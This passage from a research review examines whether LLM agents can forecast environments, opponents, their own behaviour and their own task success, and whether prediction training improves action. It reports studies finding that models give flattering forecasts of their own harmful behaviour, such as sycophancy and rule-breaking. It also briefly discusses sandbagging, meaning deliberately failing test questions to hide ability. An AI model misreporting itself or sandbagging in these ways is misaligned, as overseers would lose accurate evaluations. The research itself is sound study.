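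The study left out Claude and Gemini models because of their cost. Later in 2026, *Agentic World Modeling* still described deciding when to simulate and how to use the result as central open challenges. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) cites the same findings as a reason to give agents the world model's estimate of the current state as well as its simulations. Both rely on the original results, which provide little evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would use an exact simulator.

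### Wrong about actions nobody took

A learned model, unlike an exact copy, may be accurate only for familiar actions, as MuZero's was. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors on unfamiliar actions in models that control simulated robots and simple moving objects. These models turn an image into a list of numbers, called an encoding, and predict the encoding that will follow an action. A planner then looks for actions whose predicted result is close to the encoding of a goal image.

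A model that predicts image encodings can have low prediction error and still be useless for planning. If it gives every image the same encoding, its predictions are always exactly right but give the planner no information. Designers prevent this by adding a training objective that keeps the encodings informative. On a robot-arm task, a model trained without such an objective did about as well as random actions, succeeding in 11% of episodes compared with 14%.

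Wang and colleagues studied two models that had this protection. They took a recorded step with starting encoding z, action a and resulting encoding z′, then calculated the error

E(a) = ‖P(z, a) − z′‖²,

where P(z, a) is the model's prediction. They kept z and z′ fixed and changed the action slightly in the direction that should reduce the error most. In many of the 10,000 steps they tested in each environment, the changed action had a lower error than the action that had really produced z′. If z′ were the goal, a planner would prefer the changed action.

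The researchers then performed 1,000 of these changed actions for each model, environment and size of change. On average, the results differed from the recorded ones, and larger changes produced larger differences. This is not very surprising, because the recorded action reproduces its own result, so any other action can at best equal it. Unless a model's predictions are perfect, a small enough change will usually reduce the error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the misleading alternatives at small changes, but they found that many remained at the largest change they tested.

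Their remedy, action-consequence alignment, adds a penalty during training when the changed actions have a lower average error than the recorded ones. It raised planning success in every comparison, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain, from 82.0% to 95.8%, was on a strict version of a task in which a dot must pass through a doorway between two rooms. Many of the other gains were only a few points. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, because the researchers tuned the new method's settings for each environment and repeated the planning, but not the training, with different random seeds.

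A further experiment suggests that missing experience is part of the cause. The researchers trained a model on 5% of the usual data, performed the actions it wrongly preferred, and added the true results to its training data. This improved planning more than adding the same number of randomly changed actions.

Language models have similar trouble when they serve as simulators. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) used the board game Diplomacy, in which all players' orders take effect at once. An agent planned with a language model as its simulator, and the researchers then replayed its orders in the real game engine. When the simulation left out the other players' orders, it overestimated how well the plans would work. Letting the agent choose from more candidate actions increased the predicted gain but not the real gain.

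Random forecasting errors alone can produce this pattern. Suppose every candidate has a true gain of zero, and the forecasts have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of two forecasts will average 0.56, and the highest of ten will average 1.54. Searching more candidates therefore produces larger overestimates without making the agent better off.

### Predicting an opponent without adapting

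In Diplomacy, the model's forecasts were poor when it did not know what the other players would do. In simpler games, language models have predicted the other player well and still failed to act on their predictions. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes, a game about two people who want to spend an evening together but prefer different activities. The other player, a simple program, alternated between the two activities.

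Suppose a player scores 10 for a shared evening at their favourite activity, 7 for a shared evening at the other one, and nothing for an evening apart. If the other player is a program that alternates between the two activities, a player who matches it averages 8.5 per round, while one who always picks the favourite averages 5. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 failed to match the alternation even though it could predict the program's moves. It coordinated better when they asked it to predict the next move before choosing its own. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not write out any reasoning before choosing. Asking for the prediction first put it in the text on which the choice was based.

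Failing to adapt can also be sensible. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 kept defecting against a player that defected once and then always cooperated, even when the researchers told it what the other player would do. This maximised its own points, since defecting scores more whatever the other player does. A test of whether a model acts on its predictions therefore needs a game where the best move depends on what the other player will do.

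*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) uses such a game to separate the ability to predict other agents, which it calls literal theory of mind, from the ability to adapt to them, which it calls functional theory of mind. It measures functional theory of mind by regret. Models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player choosing at random would have an average regret of 1 per round.

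| Player | Moves predicted | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

Llama 2 70B correctly predicted almost every move but played only about as well as chance. Playing each move equally often is a sound defence against an unknown opponent, but it gives up the advantage against one that always plays rock. The version trained for chat predicted slightly worse and may have played slightly better, though the uncertainty ranges for the two models' regret overlap. The prediction task only required continuing a repeated pattern, which is very easy for a language model, so Llama 2 70B's high score does not show that it had worked out anything about the opponent.

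These models are old, and later ones vary widely in how well they coordinate. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of agents played the Battle of the Sexes repeatedly. By the final rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate. The agents played each other instead of a fixed program, so the results don't show how well each model predicted its partner.

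Models can fail to act on a prediction even after stating it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) estimated models' beliefs from their internal activity and found that the models earned less than they would have by choosing the best response to those beliefs. The same was true of beliefs the models had already stated.

### Forecasting accuracy and trading returns

Prediction markets offer another way to compare forecasts with choices, because a forecaster can trade on its predictions. Yang and colleagues calculate an average return for each model alongside its Brier score. A fixed rule bets one unit of money on whichever side is better value given the model's probability and the market price. The model does not place the trade itself, so it has no chance to bet against its own beliefs.

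Even under this rule, the more accurate forecaster can lose money, because a trade is profitable on average when the forecast is on the same side of the price as the true probability, however inaccurate it is. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.70, a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs $0.60, and the opposite contract costs $0.40. One forecaster says 0.95 and another says 0.58. Their excess errors are 0.0625 and 0.0144, so the second is much more accurate. But the first buys the contract on the event and gets back an average of 0.70 / 0.60, or about $1.17, for each dollar spent. The second buys the opposite contract and gets back an average of 0.30 / 0.40, or $0.75.

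When models trade for themselves, their returns also depend on which markets they enter, how much they bet and when. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave models real money to trade on two platforms over the same four weeks in early 2026. The same models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket, so forecasting skill alone can't explain the difference. Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost only 1.8% on Polymarket, although *Prediction Arena* describes its trading there as high in volume and low in accuracy. Newer models traded with simulated money for only three days, too short a period to show whether they do better.

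The margin for profit is also small. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), prices in busy markets are usually close to calibrated, and an agent can expect to improve on their Brier score by only about 0.01 to 0.03. A few badly sized bets can easily lose more than this advantage earns, so a model's profit or loss over a few weeks is weak evidence of how well it forecasts.

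## Can a model forecast its own behaviour and its own success?

A model needs to know about an election to forecast its result, but to forecast its own profit from betting on the election, it also needs to know which bets it will place. Similarly, an agent that predicts whether it will finish a task needs to know both what it will do and what its actions will lead to.

If π(a) is the chance that the agent takes action a, and p(a) is the chance that this action leads to success, then

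P(success | I act) = Σ π(a) p(a),

summed over all actions. If the agent believes these chances to be π̂(a) and p̂(a), its forecast is wrong by

Σ π̂(a) [p̂(a) − p(a)] + Σ [π̂(a) − π(a)] p(a).

The first sum comes from errors about consequences, and the second from errors about the agent's own behaviour.

Suppose a coding agent knows that a patch has an 80% chance of success if it tests the patch before submitting it, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. It expects to run the tests 90% of the time but actually runs them 40% of the time, so it forecasts a 75% chance of success when the true chance is 50%. If testing made no difference to success, this misjudgement would not make the forecast wrong. A second error can also cancel the first. If the agent also wrongly believed that tested patches succeed only 52% of the time, it would forecast about 50% and be right by accident. Over a long task,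 an agent's small misjudgements of its own behaviour compound, as errors about consequences do.

### Predicting behaviour across many situations

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models' forecasts of their own behaviour on nine evaluations, including demographic bias, lying under pressure and rule-breaking by agents. In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers exam questions, a user insists on a different answer, and the researchers record how often the model abandons a correct answer. They asked the model to predict this rate for each exam subject, then calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A correlation of 0 means the predictions were no guide to which subjects had high rates, and 1 means they tracked the differences perfectly. The study had twelve entries. Six were small and medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude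 Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning.

A model could do well on this test using only knowledge of how AI systems usually behave. So the researchers also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and predicted its behaviour from other models' answers about themselves.

| Information given | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
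|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be chance. The +0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors, so it may make the other models look better than they are. The result is much the same without averaging. Each model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models.

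Models also showed no special advantage in interpreting their own records. When a model was given its measured rates in other situations, it predicted its own behaviour with a correlation of +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records as an outside analyst, reached +0.28.

These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing distinctive to know about itself. The models were nearly alike in exam accuracy, since they found the same subjects hard. But they differed greatly in which situations led them to break an airline's rules while acting as its customer service agent. In that evaluation, though, they made their forecasts after seeing only the opening of a conversation, so they may have failed partly because a long exchange is hard to predict.

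After the researchers accounted for the average behaviour of other models, self-predictions made with the exact questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with a model's behaviour. This is a small sign of individual self-knowledge, but the correlation could also come from anything else about the questions that the average missed.

Asking models about themselves clearly made their answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when given only a description and by 9 points when given the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they planned. In the earlier formula, these models tend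 to give too little weight to their own harmful actions, even if they know what those actions would cause.

The leading models showed no clear improvement over the smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed the comparison, their correlations when predicting from a description were 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible. Some leading models never misbehaved on certain agent evaluations, which left no differences between situations for them to predict.

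### Predicting a single answer

Earlier research had been more encouraging. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict details of their answer to a specific prompt, such as its second character, without writing the answer first. Before any special training, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common response.

The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's answers with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Because each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, general ability can't explain the advantage.

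In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's answers by training it on another model's responses, without retraining its forecasts. Where its answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. This suggests that, when forecasting, the model partly works out what it would answer, which they call self-simulation.

Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They could not beat the common-response baseline when asked to predict the main character of a story they would write or the length of their own response, because a model can't produce a whole story internally before giving a one-word answer. They also had no special insight into whether they would give in to a user's doubts. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

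*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model only because the two had different training data or learn different patterns easily. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts that self-simulation uses information an outsider lacks, but argues that a model can simulate its answer without representing its own internal states. This matters a good deal for claims about introspection but less for forecasting, since a simulated answer can be an accurate forecast whatever the model understands about itself.

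Models may be able to make such forecasts without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as predicting one of the first ten words they would write. Across the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

They also tested whether GPT-5.2 could predict its choices after longer deliberation. The model reasoned through each of a set of ethical dilemmas ten times, choosing between two options each time. The researchers then asked it, without letting it reason, to predict the choice it would make after reasoning, and separately asked it to choose immediately. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were.

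Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has access to its later behaviour. But asking for a prediction may just make a model consider the dilemma more carefully, so that it gives a better answer to the dilemma instead of a forecast of itself. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis.

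These positive results concern single responses, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations. They tested whether one skill brings the other by giving four models training similar to Binder and colleagues':

| Model | Accuracy at predicting single answers | Correlation with behaviour across situations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
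| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting their answer to a given prompt, but hardly any better at describing how they tend to behave. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model already computes its next answer internally, so training only has to connect that computation to the forecast. They suggest that the model does not compute how often it behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations while answering any one question. They present this as a hypothesis and did not examine the models' internal activity.

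Training models directly on records of how often they showed a behaviour made all four better at predicting that behaviour, but it also changed how often they showed it, most of all in Llama. A forecast learned from the records can therefore describe the model as it was before training. The improvement in prediction did not extend consistently to other kinds of behaviour.

### Forecasting success

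To forecast its own success, a model must predict not only what it will do but also whether its actions will work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, though Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

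The researchers then offered the models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct solution and costing $1 for a wrong one. Each model could solve half of the tasks. A model that rated every task at 80% would accept them all and break even on average. GPT-4.1 behaved much like this, and repeated failures hardly changed its forecasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve, and its stated confidence had fallen only slightly, so the gain came mostly from greater caution.

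Barkan and colleagues found that all the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success. The losses came mainly from bad forecasts, not from a failure to act on them. This differs from one-step decisions, where there were gaps between models' beliefs and their choices. Decisions may follow forecasts less closely in other settings, because these models had to write down their chance of success immediately before deciding, in the same reply.

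Overconfidence can also make it harder for a model to hide its abilities. To score 50% on a test, a model could fail some questions on purpose, but it would have to predict correctly which of the others it can answer. An overconfident model would score below its target, and Barkan and colleagues expect that evaluators could probably notice.

In a third experiment, ten models repaired faults in real software, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and forecast their success after each call. Only four were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting a solution than after the first call. The Claude Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, but their confidence on tasks they would fail also rose, though more slowly, so their forecasts improved early on and then got worse. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

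*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in stronger agents on 100 harder repair tasks. One copy of a model did the task and another forecast the result. Before the work began, the forecasting copy could read the software but not run it. Afterwards, it could also see the proposed repair.

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the repair | AUROC before work began | AUROC after the repair |
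|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished repair did not improve any model's forecasts, although with 100 tasks the apparent declines could be due to chance. One model first gave a 45% chance of success because the repair depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it could not look up. After seeing a plausible repair, it raised its forecast to 82%, but the repair failed.

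Doubts that arose during the work were no more informative. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed.

Telling the forecaster to look for bugs lowered its estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the drop was about the same whether the repair worked or not. Someone who knows a model's actual success rate can correct overconfidence more accurately with a simple statistical adjustment than with this instruction. The adjustment brought GPT's calibration error down to 0.01, but it can't help a forecaster distinguish successes from failures if it gives both the same scores.

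The runs that Kaddour and colleagues studied lasted at most about 15 minutes. They are weak evidence of how well an agent would forecast its success on work that takes hours, where it would have to predict many more of its own choices.

### Training an agent to forecast its success

Training can improve such forecasts without making the agent more capable. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) worked with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in three text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its chance, c, of eventually succeeding. It earned a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y was 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is 1 minus the Brier score of a single forecast.

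The first experiments trained the agent on recorded attempts. The table compares its forecasts with those of a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The last column shows the trained agent's AUROC after Hathidara removed the influence of these two factors.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length only | After training, both factors removed |
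|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The simple predictor beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a forecaster can score well just by lowering its predicted chance of success as time passes. The trained agent had learned more than this, because its AUROC stayed well above chance after removing both factors. With the same adjustment, the untrained agent's AUROC was between 0.479 and 0.534, close to chance.

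Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld, rewarding both task success and accurate forecasts. The ranges below cover four versions of the forecasting reward.

| Measure in ALFWorld | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20.1% | 18.9–20.3% |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
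| AUROC between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

Much of the large improvement in calibration came from learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, but the untrained agent's average forecast was 47.5%. A forecaster that gave a forecast of 5.7% at every step would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943, or about 0.054, which is as good as the worst of the trained versions. But its AUROC would be 0.5, so the rise in AUROC is better evidence that the agent learned something about individual cases.

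The agent mostly learned to recognise hard tasks sooner. In a check with random variation switched off, the untrained agent gave itself a 50% chance of success at the first step of all 64 tasks. It could already rank tasks quite well, but only after seeing the result of its first action. The trained agent began to rank them at the first step, where AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Over the first three steps, the improvement in ranking was clearly distinguishable from chance for only one of the four versions.

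The agent did not become detectably better at telling successful attempts from failing ones at the same task, though this comparison is imprecise because only 15 to 20 tasks in each version had attempts of both kinds. Telling attempts apart is also harder than forecasting failure on a hard task. The agent can forecast that failure without knowing which approach it will take, because every approach it is likely to take has a low chance of success. To recognise a failing attempt, it has to notice what is going wrong in its current approach.

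In ALFWorld, the agent's forecasts improved by every overall measure, but it completed about as many tasks as before. A developer who tested only the forecasts would have recorded substantial progress, even though the agent was no better at the tasks.

The result was different in TextWorld, where task success rose from 14.6% to 26.2%. The agent also became better at recognising failing attempts during the first three steps, but not over whole episodes. Because the training rewarded success as well as accurate forecasts, the agent may have become more competent without using its forecasts to choose its actions.

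## Does training a model to predict make it act better?

Comparing models can't show whether better forecasts improve an agent's actions, because a model with more knowledge will usually forecast and act better even if it never uses a forecast. Training a model on prediction and then measuring how it acts is a more direct test.

The main difficulty is that this training also gives the model more experience of the environment. A model that learns to predict what a computer prints after each command will read thousands of commands, file names and error messages. It might act better only because it learned which commands exist. A fair comparison needs another model that sees the same material without learning to predict it, or that learns from false results. This matters because the experiment with wrong observations, mentioned in the first section, made agents' predictions much worse but barely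 changed their success.

### A comparison of one model before and after

*Qwen-AgentWorld* used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict the results of an agent's actions. The model read a record of the agent's earlier actions and their results, along with its next action, then reasoned about what would happen and wrote out the result it expected. Another language model compared this prediction with the real result and scored it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. A program also checked whether some of the predictions were right. The training rewarded predictions that scored well. The model did not carry out tasks or call tools during this training.

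The researchers then used the model as an agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the model's success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, or from about 30 tasks to 35. It also improved on six other tests, three of which covered kinds of task absent from the prediction training.

The researchers measured prediction by searching the agent's reasoning on Terminal-Bench for explicit forecasts of what a command would do. They counted a forecast as correct if its meaning matched the actual result. Accuracy rose from 69.9% before the training to 78.3% after. They call this direct evidence that the agent succeeded more often because it had become better at predicting before acting.

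The comparison doesn't support such a strong claim because it has no control model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on another reasoning task. *Qwen-AgentWorld* notes that predicting results takes reasoning, knowledge, and the ability to follow instructions and handle long texts, and practice at any of these could help an agent.

Acting better could also have caused the rise in accuracy. Each model was scored only on forecasts about commands it had chosen itself, and only on turns where it happened to write a forecast. An agent that always wrote "this will work" would go from 70% to 78% accuracy if the share of its commands that worked rose by the same amount.

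If better prediction caused the gains, they might be largest where prediction improved most. The available figures don't show this pattern:

| Kind of task | Prediction score out of 100 | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Typing commands | 46.1 → 54.0 | 33.3 → 39.6 |
| Repairing software | 47.6 → 65.6 | 64.5 → 67.9 |
| Searching the web | 26.0 → 36.7 | 33.4 → 46.2 |

The prediction scores come from a related model with more extensive training, and the agent scores use different scales, so comparing them is only a rough check. Still, predictions improved most for software repair, where the agent's performance improved least.

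### Matched training runs

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, compared pairs of training runs that differed only in whether the model learned to predict. In both runs, a model attempted each command-line task 16 times, and reinforcement learning favoured attempts that passed the task's final tests. In one run, the training also raised the probability that the model gave to whatever the terminal had actually printed. It minimised

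L = L_reward − (0.05 / Z) Σ log p(x_t),

where L_reward is the usual reinforcement learning objective, p(x_t) is the probability the model gave to token x_t of the output after reading everything before it, and Z is the length of the output. Both models read the terminal's output as they worked and had the same number of attempts, so they had similar amounts of experience.

The researchers then tested each model's predictions on 2,168 recorded attempts by a stronger model. Because every model had to predict the results of the same commands, none could score better by choosing commands with predictable results. The table shows each model's average prediction error per token and its success on 100 new tasks of the kind used in training.

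| Model | Measure | Before training | Reward only | Reward and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Prediction error | 0.29 | almost unchanged | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Success | 34.2% | 54.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Prediction error | 0.24 | almost unchanged | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | Success | 35.3% | 60.3% | 65.0% |

If the logarithms are natural, an error of 0.29 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 75%, and an error of 0.07 means about 93%. Errors fell less on unfamiliar kinds of task, for instance from 0.46 to 0.32.

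The researchers emphasise that prediction training roughly doubled success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the number of successes was small. Out of 445 attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 23 times with prediction training and 12 times without it, and the 14-billion model succeeded 48 times with it and 23 without. A version of the smaller model that had first learned from expert demonstrations succeeded 35 times with prediction training and 34 without.

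This is evidence that learning to predict helps an agent act, and it is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison. But it doesn't show that the agent used better forecasts to choose its commands. A model learns something from every attempt when it is trained to predict, but it learns little from reward on a task where every attempt fails. The extra learning might have helped by improving the model's general understanding of terminals. Another training run with outputs swapped between commands would help distinguish these explanations.

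When Shrivastava and colleagues doubled the weight on prediction from 0.05 to 0.1, the agent's performance levelled off or declined. At 0.2, some runs collapsed, and the agents produced output that was easy to predict but useless for the task.

They also continued training their best 8-billion-parameter model on prediction alone, without any reward. Success rose by 3.8 percentage points on familiar kinds of task and by 10.0 points on a set of script-writing tasks, where it had started at about 11%. It rose by 5.2 points on another set and fell by 3.9 on a fourth. These are the best results reached during the extra training, so they probably overstate its benefit. On the three less familiar sets, the researchers also used only attempts in which every command was well formed.

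The proposed explanation for the mixed results is that a script's error message often points to what needs fixing, while other tasks depend on files and settings that the terminal doesn't display. For those tasks, learning to predict the terminal's output teaches the agent less about what to do.

### The same experience, taught differently

Two models trained to predict from the same records can act very differently. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) collected a model's attempts at tasks and split them into steps, each with a history, an action and the result. One version of the model learned by imitation to reproduce the exact text of the result, without reasoning first. The other reasoned before predicting, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when its prediction was close enough in meaning to the real result. The paper then tested both versions as agents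 on household tasks in ALFWorld and customer service tasks in τ²-Bench.

| Training | ALFWorld success | τ²-Bench success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Prediction by imitation | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Prediction by reinforcement learning | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Prediction by imitation, then task reward | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| Prediction by reinforcement learning, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

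Both versions learned from the same data, so exposure to the environment can't explain why one improved and the other got worse. But the two training methods differ in more than how well they teach prediction. Imitation trained the model to write the environment's replies without reasoning, which may have disrupted how it behaved as an agent. Later training on task reward reversed the decline, and the model then did about as well on ALFWorld as one that had never learned to predict. Reinforcement learning gave the model practice in reasoning about the tasks, which could have helped even if its forecasts had not improved.

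In 2025, researchers at Meta supplemented expert demonstrations with prediction, in a method they called "early experience". At each point in a demonstration, the agent also tries actions that the expert did not take. It then learns both to predict the results of all these actions and to copy the expert. The baseline agent only copies the expert.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports that ALFWorld success rose in the original experiments from 78.1% to 82.8% on familiar kinds of task and from 64.1% to 70.3% on unfamiliar ones. When the same researchers repeated the comparison, the gains were only 0.7 and 0.5 points, well within the variation between runs. On τ²-Bench, success went from 43.7% to 43.3%.

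Early experience also has the problem of unequal exposure, because the baseline never sees the results of actions other than the expert's. In another version of the method, the agent learns from written explanations of why the expert's action was better than the alternatives. In the original experiments, this raised success to 82.0% and 71.1%, about as much as learning to predict did. The benefit may therefore come from seeing the alternatives rather than from prediction in particular. These success rates don't measure how much the agent's predictions improved.

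### Better forecasts for an unchanged agent

Researchers can avoid the side effects of training by improving only the forecasts an agent receives. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with WorldEvolver, a system described in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*. The agent drafts an action, a simulator predicts the result, and the agent chooses again after seeing the prediction. The same language model serves as both agent and simulator, and its parameters never change. The simulator improves by storing the real results of past actions, looking up the most similar ones and writing rules for itself after mistakes. It shows the agent only high-confidence predictions.

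The table gives results for one model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with a standard agent design. It includes an earlier simulator that looks up examples in a fixed library. ScienceWorld is a set of text-based science tasks, and a task counts as completed if any of the agent's five attempts succeeds.

| Simulator | ALFWorld predictions exactly right | ALFWorld tasks completed | ScienceWorld predictions exactly right | ScienceWorld tasks completed |
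|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 23.9% | n/a | 44.4% |
| Fixed library | 20.1% | 22.4% | 14.9% | 43.3% |
| WorldEvolver | 52.9% | 26.1% | 51.6% | 52.2% |

Without stored experience, the simulator's predictions were exactly right 3.6% of the time on ALFWorld and 0.4% on ScienceWorld. WorldEvolver made them far more accurate, but the agent completed only three more of the 134 ALFWorld tasks and seven more of the 90 ScienceWorld tasks than with no simulator. A stronger agent model, GPT-5.4-mini, did better with WorldEvolver in two of four comparisons and worse in the other two. The fixed library lowered success in all eight comparisons across models, agent designs and environments, so a simulator can become much more accurate and still mislead the agent.

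Zhang and colleagues also tested WorldEvolver while repeatedly clearing its memory. On ScienceWorld, the share of predictions that were exactly right fell from 51.6% to 20.7%, but the agent completed only about 1 percentage point fewer tasks. The two tests were not quite equivalent, because the agent kept its memory across the five attempts at each task. The researchers add that a wrong forecast lowers success only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct once it sees the real result.

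### Training on reward alone

When Shrivastava and colleagues trained two models on reward alone, both became much more successful, but their prediction error hardly changed. An agent described in the first section likewise kept improving at its tasks after its predictions had stopped getting better. If acting well depended on forecasting well, training only for success might also have improved the predictions.

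These results show that an agent can get much better at its task without improving on a general test of prediction. They don't rule out an improvement in the predictions that matter for the task. The test averages the error over every token the terminal prints, and much of that text may be irrelevant. An agent might learn to predict which command will break a program without getting better at predicting the rest of the output. Another possibility is that the agent knew enough about terminals from the start and learned from the reward to use that knowledge.

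### Does the written prediction affect the choice?

Giving an agent a forecast can change what it does. Zhang and colleagues gave one agent no forecasts, unreliable forecasts or perfect forecasts, and compared its actions with a teacher's. Compared with having no forecasts, the agent matched the teacher more often with perfect forecasts and less often with unreliable ones. Nothing else about the agent changed, so the forecasts must have influenced its choices. But the agent didn't make these forecasts itself, and an agent may treat its own forecasts differently.

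*WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to design molecules with a good combination of five properties, using at most 3,000 evaluations. Before submitting a molecule, the agent had to write its own prediction of the molecule's properties. Reinforcement learning then rewarded a weighted sum of the molecule's score and the prediction's accuracy.

An agent that could use tools but made no predictions found molecules with an average best score of 4.07 over five runs. Instructing it to predict first, without any training, raised this to 4.33, and the full method, with training, reached 4.39. Over 80% of the improvement came with the instruction alone, and the further gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Prediction error fell during training, but Li and colleagues did not include a molecule-design agent trained only on the molecules' scores, so the further gain could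 have come from the part of the reward based on those scores.

The instruction may have helped because the predictions were informative, or because writing them made the model consider each property before submitting a molecule. Testing an agent told to discuss the properties at similar length, without predicting them, would help distinguish these explanations. Instructions to predict don't always help. When a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed molecules without tools, its best score was 3.97 without predictions and 3.94 with them.

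Prediction training can also improve an agent without requiring it to write forecasts. In *ECHO*, training adjusted the probabilities that the model gave to the terminal's output, but did not ask for forecasts in its reasoning before each command. The model may have written some anyway, but its success is not evidence that they guided it, because what it learned could have shaped its commands directly.

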